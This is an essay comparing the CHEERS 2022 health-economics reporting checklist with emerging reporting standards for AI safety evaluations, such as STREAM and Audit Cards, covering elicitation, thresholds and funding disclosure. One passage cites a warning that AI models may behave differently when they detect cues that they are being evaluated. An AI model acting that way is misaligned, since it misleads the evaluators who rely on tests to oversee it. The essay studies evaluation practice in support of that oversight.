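# Health economics reporting checklists as a template for AI safety evaluation reports

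## What does CHEERS 2022 ask for, and what is an AI safety evaluation?

CHEERS 2022 (Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards) is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of what health care costs and what it achieves. Its 28 items cover what a reader needs to follow such a study, including which treatments the researchers compared, which numbers they used in the calculation, how uncertain the result is, and who paid for the work. It is guidance for authors, journal editors and peer reviewers, and it has no legal force.

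Before AI companies release a model, they test whether it could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish the results in a model report, which many companies call a system card or model card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) saw little consistency in the detail that model reports give about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so they proposed a reporting standard for such tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Health economists had a similar problem and created CHEERS in response.

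### A health economic evaluation in numbers

A health economic evaluation compares the costs and consequences of two or more ways of treating or preventing illness. The consequences are measured in different units, such as strokes avoided or days out of hospital, so economists often convert them into quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, so a year in a state of health that people value at 0.6 of full health counts as 0.6 QALYs.

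Take an invented drug for a chronic disease. Patients on the existing treatment live at a quality of 0.6. The new drug raises this to 0.7, and the analysts assume that the improvement lasts five years, so each patient gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 QALY. The drug also costs $20,000 more per patient. Dividing the extra cost by the extra health gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = $20,000 ÷ 0.5 = $40,000 per QALY

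An insurer that is willing to pay up to $50,000 for a QALY would fund the drug.

If the improvement instead wears off after three and a half years, the gain falls to 0.35 QALY, the ICER rises to about $57,000, and the insurer refuses, even though the price and the quality scores are unchanged. The decision changes at a gain of 0.4 QALY, or four years of benefit. If the clinical trial followed its patients for only two years, nobody has observed whether the benefit lasts that long, and a reader who sees only the figure of $40,000 cannot know that the decision depends on a guess about the duration.

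Real studies have many more inputs and often do much of the arithmetic in an economic model, which projects costs and health beyond what anyone has observed. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) 2022 Explanation and Elaboration*, by Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, reprints the abstract of a Canadian study of cannabinoid oil for children with Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. The analysts used inputs from the literature to simulate a group of children from age 5 to 18. Compared with two standard drugs alone, adding the oil cost $32,399 per QALY gained. The analysts also ran the calculation many times with varying inputs, and at a threshold of $50,000 the oil was the best choice in 76% of the runs. An insurer could not learn this from the ICER alone.

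### How the checklist came about, and what it is for

Husereau, Drummond and colleagues published the first version in 2013 as *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) statement*. They gave two main reasons for writing it. First, economic evaluations have more to report than clinical studies because they add costs, resource use and preferences to the medical results. Second, outside clinical trials there was no common store of data, such as a study registry or a regulator's file, that an outsider could use to check the work. Independent analysis might depend on the records individual investigators happened to keep.

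A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, first surveyed 965 medical editors. Only 55 replied, but 50 of those said they would use a standard. The task force then drew up 44 candidate items, largely from earlier checklists, and sent them to a Delphi panel, a group of experts who answer a survey in rounds. The 37 who agreed to take part came from universities, journals, government, clinical practice and the pharmaceutical industry. They scored each item for importance, and the task force ranked the items by score and kept the 24 above a cut-off. It acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary, though it had set the rules for it in advance.

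For the update, a new task force worked with a group of patient and public contributors, who reviewed the draft list and could propose items, and then ran a second Delphi panel. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, January 2022) presents the resulting 28-item checklist, which replaces the 2013 version. The new items include ones on analysis plans written in advance, how benefits fall across different groups of people, and patient involvement. Some panellists doubted that practices as new as analysis plans deserved their own items. The task force kept them, hoping that a separate item would make more researchers aware of the practice. A checklist can therefore include practices that are not yet common in its field, which is relevant to a field as young as AI evaluation.

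CHEERS covers how a study is reported and leaves how it is conducted to the analyst. For example, the analysts in one study of the drug above might take the five years of benefit from a single doctor's opinion and say so in a table. Those in a second study might use ten years of patient records but never state the figure they derived. The second is probably the better study despite its worse reporting, but a reader using the checklist would notice only the missing figure.

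For this reason, the task force strongly discourages using CHEERS as a score. Nobody has validated a scoring system for it, and a total such as "24 out of 28" would look like a grade for the research. Reviewers should instead describe how complete the reporting is for each item. Some users of the 2013 version treated it as a test of methods, and in one sample of 50 articles citing CHEERS, only 42% used it appropriately. Under the form's instructions, authors write "Not Applicable" where an item does not fit their study and "Not Reported" where the information is missing. They should avoid "Not Conducted", because the form records what the paper reports, not what the researchers did.

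CHEERS-AI is an extension of CHEERS 2022 for economic evaluations of health interventions that use AI. *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions* (Sagoo and Richardson, 2024) explains that it adds ten items to the original 28. The extension applies to studies of whether a medical AI product is worth its cost and does not cover tests of whether an AI system is dangerous.

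### The items that matter most for AI

Eight of the 28 items are directly relevant to the comparison. Husereau and colleagues explain each one fully in the Explanation and Elaboration report.

Under item 22, the broadest, authors report every analytic input with its value, range, source and any assumption about its uncertainty. The task force considers a table of all input values and their sources critical to full reporting. It suggests putting the key inputs in the main text and the complete list, including probability distributions, in a supplement. For the invented drug, one row would give the duration of benefit as five years, the range as two to eight years, and the source as extrapolation from a two-year trial.

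Items 16 and 17 cover what the analysts did with those inputs. Under item 16, they describe the economic model, explain why they chose it, and report whether it is public and where to find it. The description should be full enough for a researcher to rebuild the economic model. Under item 17, they set out their methods for transforming data, extrapolating beyond what they observed, and validating the economic model. The task force wants every assumption listed with its basis, which can be "convenience", so an author may take a shortcut if the report discloses it. It also encourages authors to give peer reviewers an unlocked copy of the economic model, since a written description usually leaves out details that affect the result.

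Authors may mark items 16 and 22 "Not Applicable" if their study has no economic model. An analysis that only adds up the costs and outcomes of patients in a single trial might not have one.

Under item 4, authors state whether they had a health economic analysis plan, a document that fixes the analysis beforehand, and where readers can find it. Readers can use the plan to check that the authors did not try several analyses and publish the most attractive one. Such plans are still uncommon. In a survey cited by the task force, only about 30% of responding UK clinical trials units always used one in some form. Authors without a plan can still satisfy item 4 by saying so.

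CHEERS 2022 has two items on uncertainty, one for methods and one for results. Under item 20, the methods item, authors describe how they examined each source of uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty arises because a study observes only some patients, and analysts can express it as an interval around the result. For uncertainty about the inputs to an economic model, analysts may change one input at a time and recalculate, or repeatedly draw all the inputs at random from their ranges, as in the study of cannabinoid oil. Structural uncertainty, which studying more patients would not remove, is doubt about the analysis itself, such as whether the economic model includes the right events or assumes the treatment works for the right length of time.

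Under item 24, authors then report how these uncertainties affect the findings. They often use a tornado diagram, a bar chart with one bar per input, in which a longer bar means that the input changes the result more. Also common is the acceptability curve, which plots the probability that a treatment is worth its cost at each threshold an insurer might use. The 76% for cannabinoid oil is one point on such a curve. Authors who used a discount rate or a time horizon should always report the effect of that choice. A discount rate reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. At 3.5% a year, a rate that appears in one of the task force's examples, the invented drug's gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.47 QALY, and its ICER rises to roughly $43,000 if the whole cost falls in the first year. The insurer would still fund the drug.

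The remaining two items cover funding and conflicts of interest. Under item 27, authors name the funder, describe its role in choosing the question and in designing, conducting and reporting the analysis, and disclose any non-monetary support. The task force justifies this with evidence that funding correlates with the direction of findings. Under item 28, authors declare their conflicts of interest according to the rules of the journal or of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They include anything readers might see as a competing interest, even if they consider themselves impartial. At a minimum, the declaration covers financial interests in the 36 months before publication.

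### How an AI safety evaluation proceeds

A safety evaluation is any test used to support a claim about the risk of an AI system. Many are capability evaluations, which measure what an AI model can do. Others examine how the model tends to behave, or whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The simplest type to describe is the automated capability evaluation, in which a computer gives the model a set of questions and grades its answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to this type from NAAIMES, an international network on AI measurement and evaluation whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

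An AI safety evaluation starts from a threat or a question. Evaluators decide why they are testing and exactly which ability to measure, and NAAIMES advises doing this before developing or running anything. For a dangerous capability, McCaslin and colleagues also want the model report to explain the threat model (who might cause harm and how the AI model could help them) and to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the evaluators conclude that the capability is absent.

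Evaluators next choose the test items, often from a public benchmark, which is a ready-made set of questions or tasks. If the items are too easy, all the strong AI models score near the top and the test can't distinguish between them. If the items were in an AI model's training data, its score may reflect memory more than ability. If there are few items, chance affects the result more.

The evaluators then have to bring out what the AI model can do, a step called elicitation. They adjust the prompts, the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers and, in some tests, the tools it can use. They also decide whether to leave its safeguards on. A model may well perform far below its ability under default settings, so weak elicitation can make a dangerous system look harmless. But if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, that score will be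 too high. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate groups: a handful for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result alone.

Once the settings are fixed, the evaluators run each test item, preferably several times, because an AI model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. This happens even at the setting meant to remove random variation, for technical reasons such as how a provider groups requests. Evaluators should keep full logs of inputs and outputs, because they cannot tell from an average score whether the model misread the instructions or found the answers online.

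Multiple-choice questions are straightforward to grade. For open-ended answers, evaluators use human experts or, increasingly, a second AI model with a marking scheme. They should compare a sample of the second model's marks with human marks. Evaluators must also decide how to combine the results of several attempts at a task. If an AI model solves a task on 30% of independent attempts, its average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A model report could give either figure as the AI model's performance on that task.

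A score means little without a comparison. Evaluators usually compare an AI model's score with that of people or an earlier model, or with a threshold fixed in advance. If the baseline is people, it matters who they were, because a claim that a model beats the average human is much more alarming if the humans were virologists than if they were students.

The last step is the claim in the model report. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model has capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons (level CB-1), but not novel ones (level CB-2). Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models. Similarly, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* assesses GPT-6 Astra against the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's own safety framework, and announces that only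 a group of testers will at first have access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

Developers run many of these tests themselves. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run others. The US center is part of the standards agency NIST, whose *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft guidance for developers, organisations that deploy AI and third-party evaluators. The research nonprofit METR is a third-party evaluator. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out AI research, it had ten business days of access and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier AI models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. An outside evaluation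 can thus depend on information from the developer, much as an academic economist may depend on a drug company's trial data.

### How close is the comparison?

Both kinds of analyst make a long series of choices to produce a number that someone else uses to make a decision. In an invented AI example, evaluators decide that a score below 50% on 200 laboratory questions rules out a dangerous capability. With a plain prompt and one attempt per question, the AI model scores 44%, and they report that the capability is absent. With a better prompt and more time to reason, the same model scores 57%, and they can no longer rule the capability out. The change in elicitation changed the conclusion, as the duration of benefit did for the drug.

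McCaslin and colleagues already cite a precedent from medicine, CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials. STREAM covers the quality of reporting and not the quality of the tests, which is the same boundary the CHEERS task force drew. CHEERS is a useful addition to CONSORT because a trial report is mostly about what happened to the patients in the trial, whereas an economic evaluation often also projects what will happen to other patients over a longer time. Health economists have to defend the assumptions behind that projection. AI evaluators make a similar leap when they move from answers on a test to a claim about harm in the world.

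The fit is looser in other respects. The QALY lets an insurer compare an epilepsy drug with a hip replacement. AI evaluators have no such common unit, so 57% on one benchmark can't be compared with 57% on another. Their conclusions also usually depend on more than a single score. Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 on a portfolio of tests and on weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in an earlier AI model. METR (2026) put its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 into words, calling it "a substantial step above" another Anthropic model on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and cited both a test result and information from the company. An analyst can recalculate an ICER with a different input, but judgements like these are harder to recalculate unless the evaluators explain how much weight they gave each piece of evidence.

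The two fields also differ in what they measure. An economist usually wants the average cost and benefit across a group of patients. A safety evaluator often wants the most that an AI model could do in capable hands, but a test can only show the most that anyone has got the model to do so far. NAAIMES also warns that a model may behave differently when it picks up cues that it is being evaluated, a problem that drugs do not pose. Publishing some details of a biological weapons test could help the people it is meant to guard against, so McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave those details out of the public report, show them to an independent party and publish that party's attestation, a signed statement that it has seen them.

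The wording of CHEERS also makes item 22 hard to apply to AI evaluations. Researchers may mark it "Not Applicable" if their study has no economic model, and an automated test of an AI model has none. Read literally, CHEERS would therefore let AI evaluators skip the item that could help them most. To use it, they would have to interpret "all analytic inputs" more broadly than health economists do, and report the prompts, the number of attempts, the grading rules and the state of the safeguards.

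## What do AI evaluation reports already disclose?

Developers usually disclose what they tested and what score the AI model got. They disclose much less about how they ran the test, and outside evaluators have said almost nothing about who chose and paid them. The evidence comes from researchers who proposed reporting standards in 2025 and 2026 and then checked published results against them. One of these standards closely resembles CHEERS.

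### STREAM, the closest counterpart to CHEERS

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025. It has 28 criteria, by coincidence the same number as CHEERS 2022, in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and who wrote the answer key |
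| Elicitation | 3 | Prompts, tools and limits on computing |
| Performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria depend on who graded the answers. A developer that used human experts meets them by describing the experts and reporting how much they agreed. A developer that used an AI model meets them by naming the model and stating whether anyone checked its grades.

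Three lead authors each drafted a version of STREAM, building on an earlier checklist by a co-author, and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, whereas the CHEERS task force used a Delphi panel. STREAM's criteria are deliberately narrow, out of concern that a company could satisfy a vague one with an empty sentence. For instance, besides describing how it made the test, a developer has to state whether it took any steps to check the answer key, such as a review by independent experts.

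Each criterion has two levels, a "minimum" and "full credit". For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and developers earn full credit by also giving the number of runs. For alternative test conditions, developers meet the minimum by reporting the results of a major change, such as removing safeguards or adding tools, or by stating that they tried none. A developer that tried none can still earn full credit by explaining why. CHEERS treats a missing analysis plan similarly.

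McCaslin and colleagues illustrate every criterion with an invented example of good reporting. In the example for alternative conditions, an AI model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding, which is software around the model that helps it work through a task. It reaches 63.7% when the evaluators also allow more computing and count the best of five attempts. The score therefore depends heavily on the set-up, but the last condition changes two things at once, so the reader cannot tell how much each contributed. In an economic evaluation, a tornado diagram would show the effect of each change separately.

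CHEERS lets health economists put their full list of inputs in a supplement, whereas STREAM requires all the information to be in the model report itself. A developer fails the criterion for human scores if its report omits them, even if the benchmark's creators published them in their own paper. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have all the evidence in one place.

They also turned their standard into a scoring system, a practice the CHEERS task force discourages. A criterion earns one point if the developer satisfies it, half a point if the developer partly satisfies it, and zero otherwise. To make grades less arbitrary, they had five people score two model reports using a late draft of the standard, then clarified the wording. They warn against using the standard directly to judge whether an AI model is safe.

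The first version of STREAM applies to benchmarks on chemical and biological capabilities, although STREAM suggests it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. It does not fully cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make the AI model misbehave, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. This is a limitation because benchmarks may not be the most important evidence. In STREAM's example of a well-explained conclusion, an uplift study is the "primary evidence", while the two benchmarks are "supporting" and "minor" evidence. An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, including that evaluators describe how they recruited participants and what they did to stop the comparison group from using AI.

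STREAM has no criterion on funding or conflicts of interest in its main text, or in the reporting template and scoring guide in its appendices. The closest it comes is asking developers to state the affiliations of the people who designed and graded a test, and their own role in any benchmark they created with an outside group. One invented example also mentions that the graders were paid and had no continuing conflicts of interest, but a developer could leave this out and still earn full credit. The lack of a criterion is surprising because McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's funding of friendly scientists as a reason for better reporting on AI.

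### What three model reports disclosed in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all worked on STREAM, used it to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had released these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades show what developers disclosed without a standard to follow. The three reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their main AI model, or had written too little about ChemBio benchmarks for a useful comparison.

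For most tests, two analysts worked separately. Each went through every element of every criterion, noted the passages that supported a judgement, and wrote a short reason for the grade. All three authors then met to discuss the grades, and resolved disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were short of time. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalising them.

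The results look best when the reports are combined. Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Eight were fully met by a test in at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and no report met the remaining seven.

No single test came close to this combined record. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Disclosure therefore varied within a company as well as between companies.

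The reports often omitted different information. All three developers used a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals and no human scores, while the other two did the reverse. The Gemini report showed only that the new model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That is much more worrying, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. The experts' scores were already public, so Google DeepMind could easily have included them.

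Other omissions would take more effort to fix. No developer gave an example question from its tests. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether they tested factual recall or planning. No developer fully described its elicitation, either. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may fear helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into training data. They recommend publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed and showing the full elicitation details to an independent party.

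The third notable omission was a concrete account of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI's safety framework refers to "indicative thresholds", but neither company explained which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Readers therefore could not work out what would change the rating, as a reader of the drug example could for the insurer's decision. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole, but they would still like it to publish in advance an indicative, revisable set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

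This evidence covers only three reports from one spring, and the graders had helped write the standard they applied. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of the grades. They also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, so a count for the Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra report might be quite different.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

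STREAM has a gap on funding. Another proposal, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has a section mainly about this subject, but it is the section that reports follow least. The paper argues that even a technically sound evaluation can mislead readers who do not know its context. It uses "audit" for any formal evaluation by an organisation, including the developer itself. Its checklist has six parts: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. In each part, auditors should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations.

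The part on integrity is close to items 27 and 28 of CHEERS. Auditors disclose how they were selected, whether the developer has paid them before, and whether they have a financial interest in it. They also describe how they are currently paid and any limits in their contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement. No question directly covers whether the developer could change or block the report, which would correspond to the funder's role in reporting under item 27. The questions about contracts and about who reviewed the findings come nearest.

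Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, the lowest of the nine.

Only three of the 20 reports contained anything on integrity, all of them by AI developers, and the details tended to concern the people who supplied human baselines, not the main evaluation team. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research or a government AI safety institute scored zero, although readers have most reason to ask about payment and contracts when an evaluator presents itself as independent. These organisations may have had no conflicts of interest, but readers could not check.

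Staufer and colleagues also interviewed people who work on evaluations. One of them, an evaluation developer at an AI company, attributed the missing details about evaluators partly to lack of time and partly to a belief that technical details are enough to show quality. Official guidance gave evaluators little reason to include them, since only eight of 21 laws, voluntary norms and company policies covered the disclosure of integrity matters, and only two covered access and resources.

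The scoring is coarse, since one sentence on a subject and several vague paragraphs could both get a 1. The sample also ends in early 2025, so it excludes later reports such as METR's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which discloses more about access.

### What is missing from the public record of scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers test results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors. The tool combines them with information about the benchmarks and AI models, then flags what is missing. The analysis, published in June 2026, covered 5,816 AI models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, whereas reading reports by hand limits a study to a few dozen documents.

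Readers can use the tool to find out what a score refers to. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" could refer to several tests. The tool traces it to accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, a benchmark in a collection by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Health economists face the same problem when a study reports "cost" without specifying whose costs it includes.

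Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether each record had the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. An ordinary benchmark requires only two settings, the temperature, which controls how much an AI model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of AI model, benchmark and metric. For tests in which the AI model acts as an agent, the minimum also includes the evaluation plan and limits, which were missing every time.

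Developers' own results were the least complete. The database had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of AI model and benchmark. For these pairs, outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none. The benchmarks were also thinly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in the tool's 28-field scheme, and the field for a link to a plan registered in advance was empty for every benchmark.

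These figures probably overstate the problem for safety evaluations, because most of the benchmarks measure general abilities and the database may omit settings that developers mention only in the text of a model report. But temperature and answer length are among the easiest inputs to report. Since they are so often missing, the same records are unlikely to contain information that is harder to report, such as how evaluators developed their prompts.

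The database also shows how often different parties report results for the same AI model and benchmark, and whether those results agree, which readers could not learn from a single report. Some 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their results differed by more than the 5% threshold that Ghosh and colleagues use. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling uncertainty, and others may come from differences in set-up.

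The tool labels each result as coming from the developer, an outside party or a collaboration between them. These labels are useful, but they depend on how the parties describe their relationship, and the "outside party" label does not show who paid. Ghosh and colleagues chose automatic collection because evaluators have not widely adopted forms that they must complete by hand. But software can collect only what someone has already published, so it cannot supply the details on payment and contracts that Staufer and colleagues found missing.

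### Standards for research papers and for running tests

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for research papers that make claims about AI safety. The code has eight principles, a three-level rubric, and a four-level disclosure scale for work that involves hazardous or commercially sensitive details. One of its central ideas is that researchers should provide stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. CHEERS, by contrast, has the same items for a study of a skin cream as for a study of heart transplants.

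In a pilot, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave in line with human values. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its main claim. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, and that range doesn't account for mistakes by the single reader. A separate audit scored eight papers on more structured treatment of uncertainty, such as a numerical statement of the remaining risk, and the scores were close to zero. Alignment researchers seem willing to write about limitations but rarely put numbers on them. They describe their uncertainty but do not report its effect on the findings, which CHEERS item 24 requires.

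Guidance on running tests also matters, because developers can disclose only what their evaluators recorded. Evaluators who follow the NAAIMES guide will already have much of what STREAM requires on runs and grading, so reporting it should take little extra work. NIST's draft guidance covers the same type of automated test.

### How the standards compare with CHEERS

The three standards for evaluation results each overlap with different parts of CHEERS. STREAM matches it most closely on inputs and on results under other conditions, but lacks Audit Cards' questions about payment and conflicts of interest. A developer that wanted to disclose everything in the table would have to combine the standards.

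| CHEERS 2022 | McCaslin and colleagues: STREAM | Staufer and colleagues: Audit Cards | Ghosh and colleagues: Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan (item 4) | Whether the developer set thresholds and interpretations in advance | Which established protocol the auditors followed, if any | Link to a plan registered in advance |
| Inputs and methods (items 16, 17 and 22) | Questions, grading, AI model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | AI model version, tools, level of access, time and computing resources | Temperature and answer length; also the plan and limits for tests of agents |
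| Sampling uncertainty (items 20 and 24) | Confidence interval or similar measure, and number of runs | No specific question; general limits on interpretation | Comparison of scores ignores sampling uncertainty |
| Results under other assumptions (items 20 and 24) | Results under major changes to the test, or a statement that there were none | No specific question | Flag where scores differ between set-ups or organisations |
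| Funding and conflicts of interest (items 27 and 28) | No criterion; affiliations of test designers and graders come nearest | Selection, payment, financial interests and contract limits | Whether the result comes from the developer, an outside party or both |

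## What would it mean to report every input of an AI evaluation?

A developer could follow STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards together and still scatter the inputs across many pages, without saying how much each could reasonably have differed. Item 22 of CHEERS addresses both problems with an input table, split between the main text and a supplement. Husereau and colleagues intend the table for reviewers who know this type of economic model, decision makers who must judge whether the results apply in their own setting, and researchers who want to repeat the analysis. They also encourage authors to describe the design of the study behind each source, because a figure from a large trial deserves more trust than one from a survey of a dozen doctors.

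Model reports have similar readers, including officials who need to know whether a release is safe and outside evaluators who want to rerun the test.

### Which inputs can change the result

Developers often test a snapshot, which is a version of the AI model saved during development. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots are often less capable than the version the public receives, so a reassuring score may be out of date by release. According to NAAIMES, the same AI model can also have materially different capabilities depending on which provider runs it, for instance because one provider has compressed it or accepts only shorter inputs.

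Active safeguards usually lower a score, because the AI model refuses some questions or a filter blocks its answers. If a malicious user can get around the safeguards, the score understates the danger. But McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that stopped the other version from refusing had also damaged its abilities.

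Evaluators who use the same benchmark may give the AI model different prompts. The research group Epoch AI found that evaluators make many such choices at every stage of running a benchmark. The Decoder reports that the four popular software libraries Epoch AI compared used different prompts and temperature settings even for GPQA-Diamond, an established set of science questions. Tools and scaffolding can matter more than the prompt's wording. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which single techniques of this type raised AI models' scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

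The most detailed evidence is about limits on computing, which evaluators measure in tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six AI models on five benchmarks with token budgets from ten to a thousand times the usual size. Their employer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the results in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on a set of medical questions every AI model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an AI model can check its own work, for example by running code. Written questions about laboratory work may be closer to the medical case, but readers can't judge this unless the evaluation report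 states the token limit.

McFadyen and colleagues also encountered missing inputs. Published evaluations on two of their benchmarks limited the time or the number of turns but gave no token budget. They had to estimate where these earlier tests would have stopped in order to compare them with their own results.

Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. Telling the AI model whether each answer was correct helped most on one of the software benchmarks and on an exam of expert knowledge. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts they allowed and whether they gave feedback between them.

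Evaluators sometimes shorten a test, and if they keep only the hardest questions, a low score is less reassuring than it looks. Graders can also raise or lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a rigid marking scheme may reject a correct answer in unexpected units, and cite evidence that AI graders favour answers from their own model family. Evaluators must also decide how to count refusals. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10 scores 50% if refusals count as wrong, but 56% if the evaluators leave them out.

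The human baseline and the rule-out threshold affect the conclusion without changing the score. A score of 54% is reassuring if the threshold is 60% and worrying if it is 50%. When evaluators derive the threshold from human scores, it depends on which people they tested.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer hires an outside evaluator to find out whether a new AI model could give a novice expert-level help in a laboratory. The test has 60 laboratory troubleshooting questions with short written answers. The evaluator runs all the questions five times, which produces 300 answers. A second AI model marks 162 of them correct, so the mean score is 54%. Before the test, the developer set a rule-out threshold of 60%, the average score of a group of science undergraduates. (An invented example in STREAM uses the same threshold for the same reason.) The developer reports that the AI model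 lacks the capability.

An input table for this test might look as follows.

| Input | Value | Source | Plausible range | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model snapshot and provider | Version saved three weeks before release, on the developer's servers | Developer's records | This version or the released one | Developer |
| Active safeguards | Refusal training on, output filter off | Developer's test settings | All on to all off | Developer |
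| Prompt | One standard instruction | Tuning on separate questions | Eight wordings tried in tuning | Evaluator |
| Tools | None | Test plan | None, or web search and a literature database | Evaluator |
| Token limit | 16,000 per answer | Default in the testing software | 16,000 to 200,000 | Nobody (default) |
| Time limit | 5 minutes per answer | Access agreement | 5 to 60 minutes | Developer |
| Attempts per question | One per run, no feedback; mean of five runs | Test plan | One attempt to best of five | Evaluator |
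| Questions | All 60 in a private set | Four biologists | All 60, or the 42 closest to the threat | Evaluator |
| Grader | AI model that agreed with experts on 90% of a sample | Evaluator's check of 60 answers | AI model or human experts | Evaluator |
| Refusals | 12 of 300 answers, counted as wrong | Test logs | Counted as wrong or left out | Evaluator |
| Human baseline | 60%, from 20 science undergraduates | Developer's earlier study | 55% to 65% | Developer |
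| Rule-out threshold | 60% | Plan dated before the test | 55% to 65% | Developer |

A reader who sees only "54%, below the threshold of 60%" would not know that the AI model had five minutes per question and no internet access. Nor would they know that the evaluator never chose a token limit and used the software's default, which is at the bottom of the plausible range.

The last column is an addition to item 22. CHEERS covers the funder's role under item 27, where authors describe it in general terms. Here the developer, which is also the funder, made five of the 12 choices, including the threshold that its own product had to stay below. That may be reasonable, since only the developer can supply the snapshot and it fixed the threshold in advance, but readers need to know who made these choices to take that into account.

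The "plausible range" column is harder to fill in for an AI evaluation than for an economic model, because most of the inputs are choices with no true value to estimate. Some inputs do have a true value. For example, the scores of twenty undergraduates give an imprecise estimate of how science undergraduates in general would score, and a statistician could describe that uncertainty with a probability distribution, as health economists do under item 22. But the evaluator chooses whether to allow web search, and no amount of extra data would show which setting was correct. Health economists also have a few inputs of this kind, such as the discount rate.

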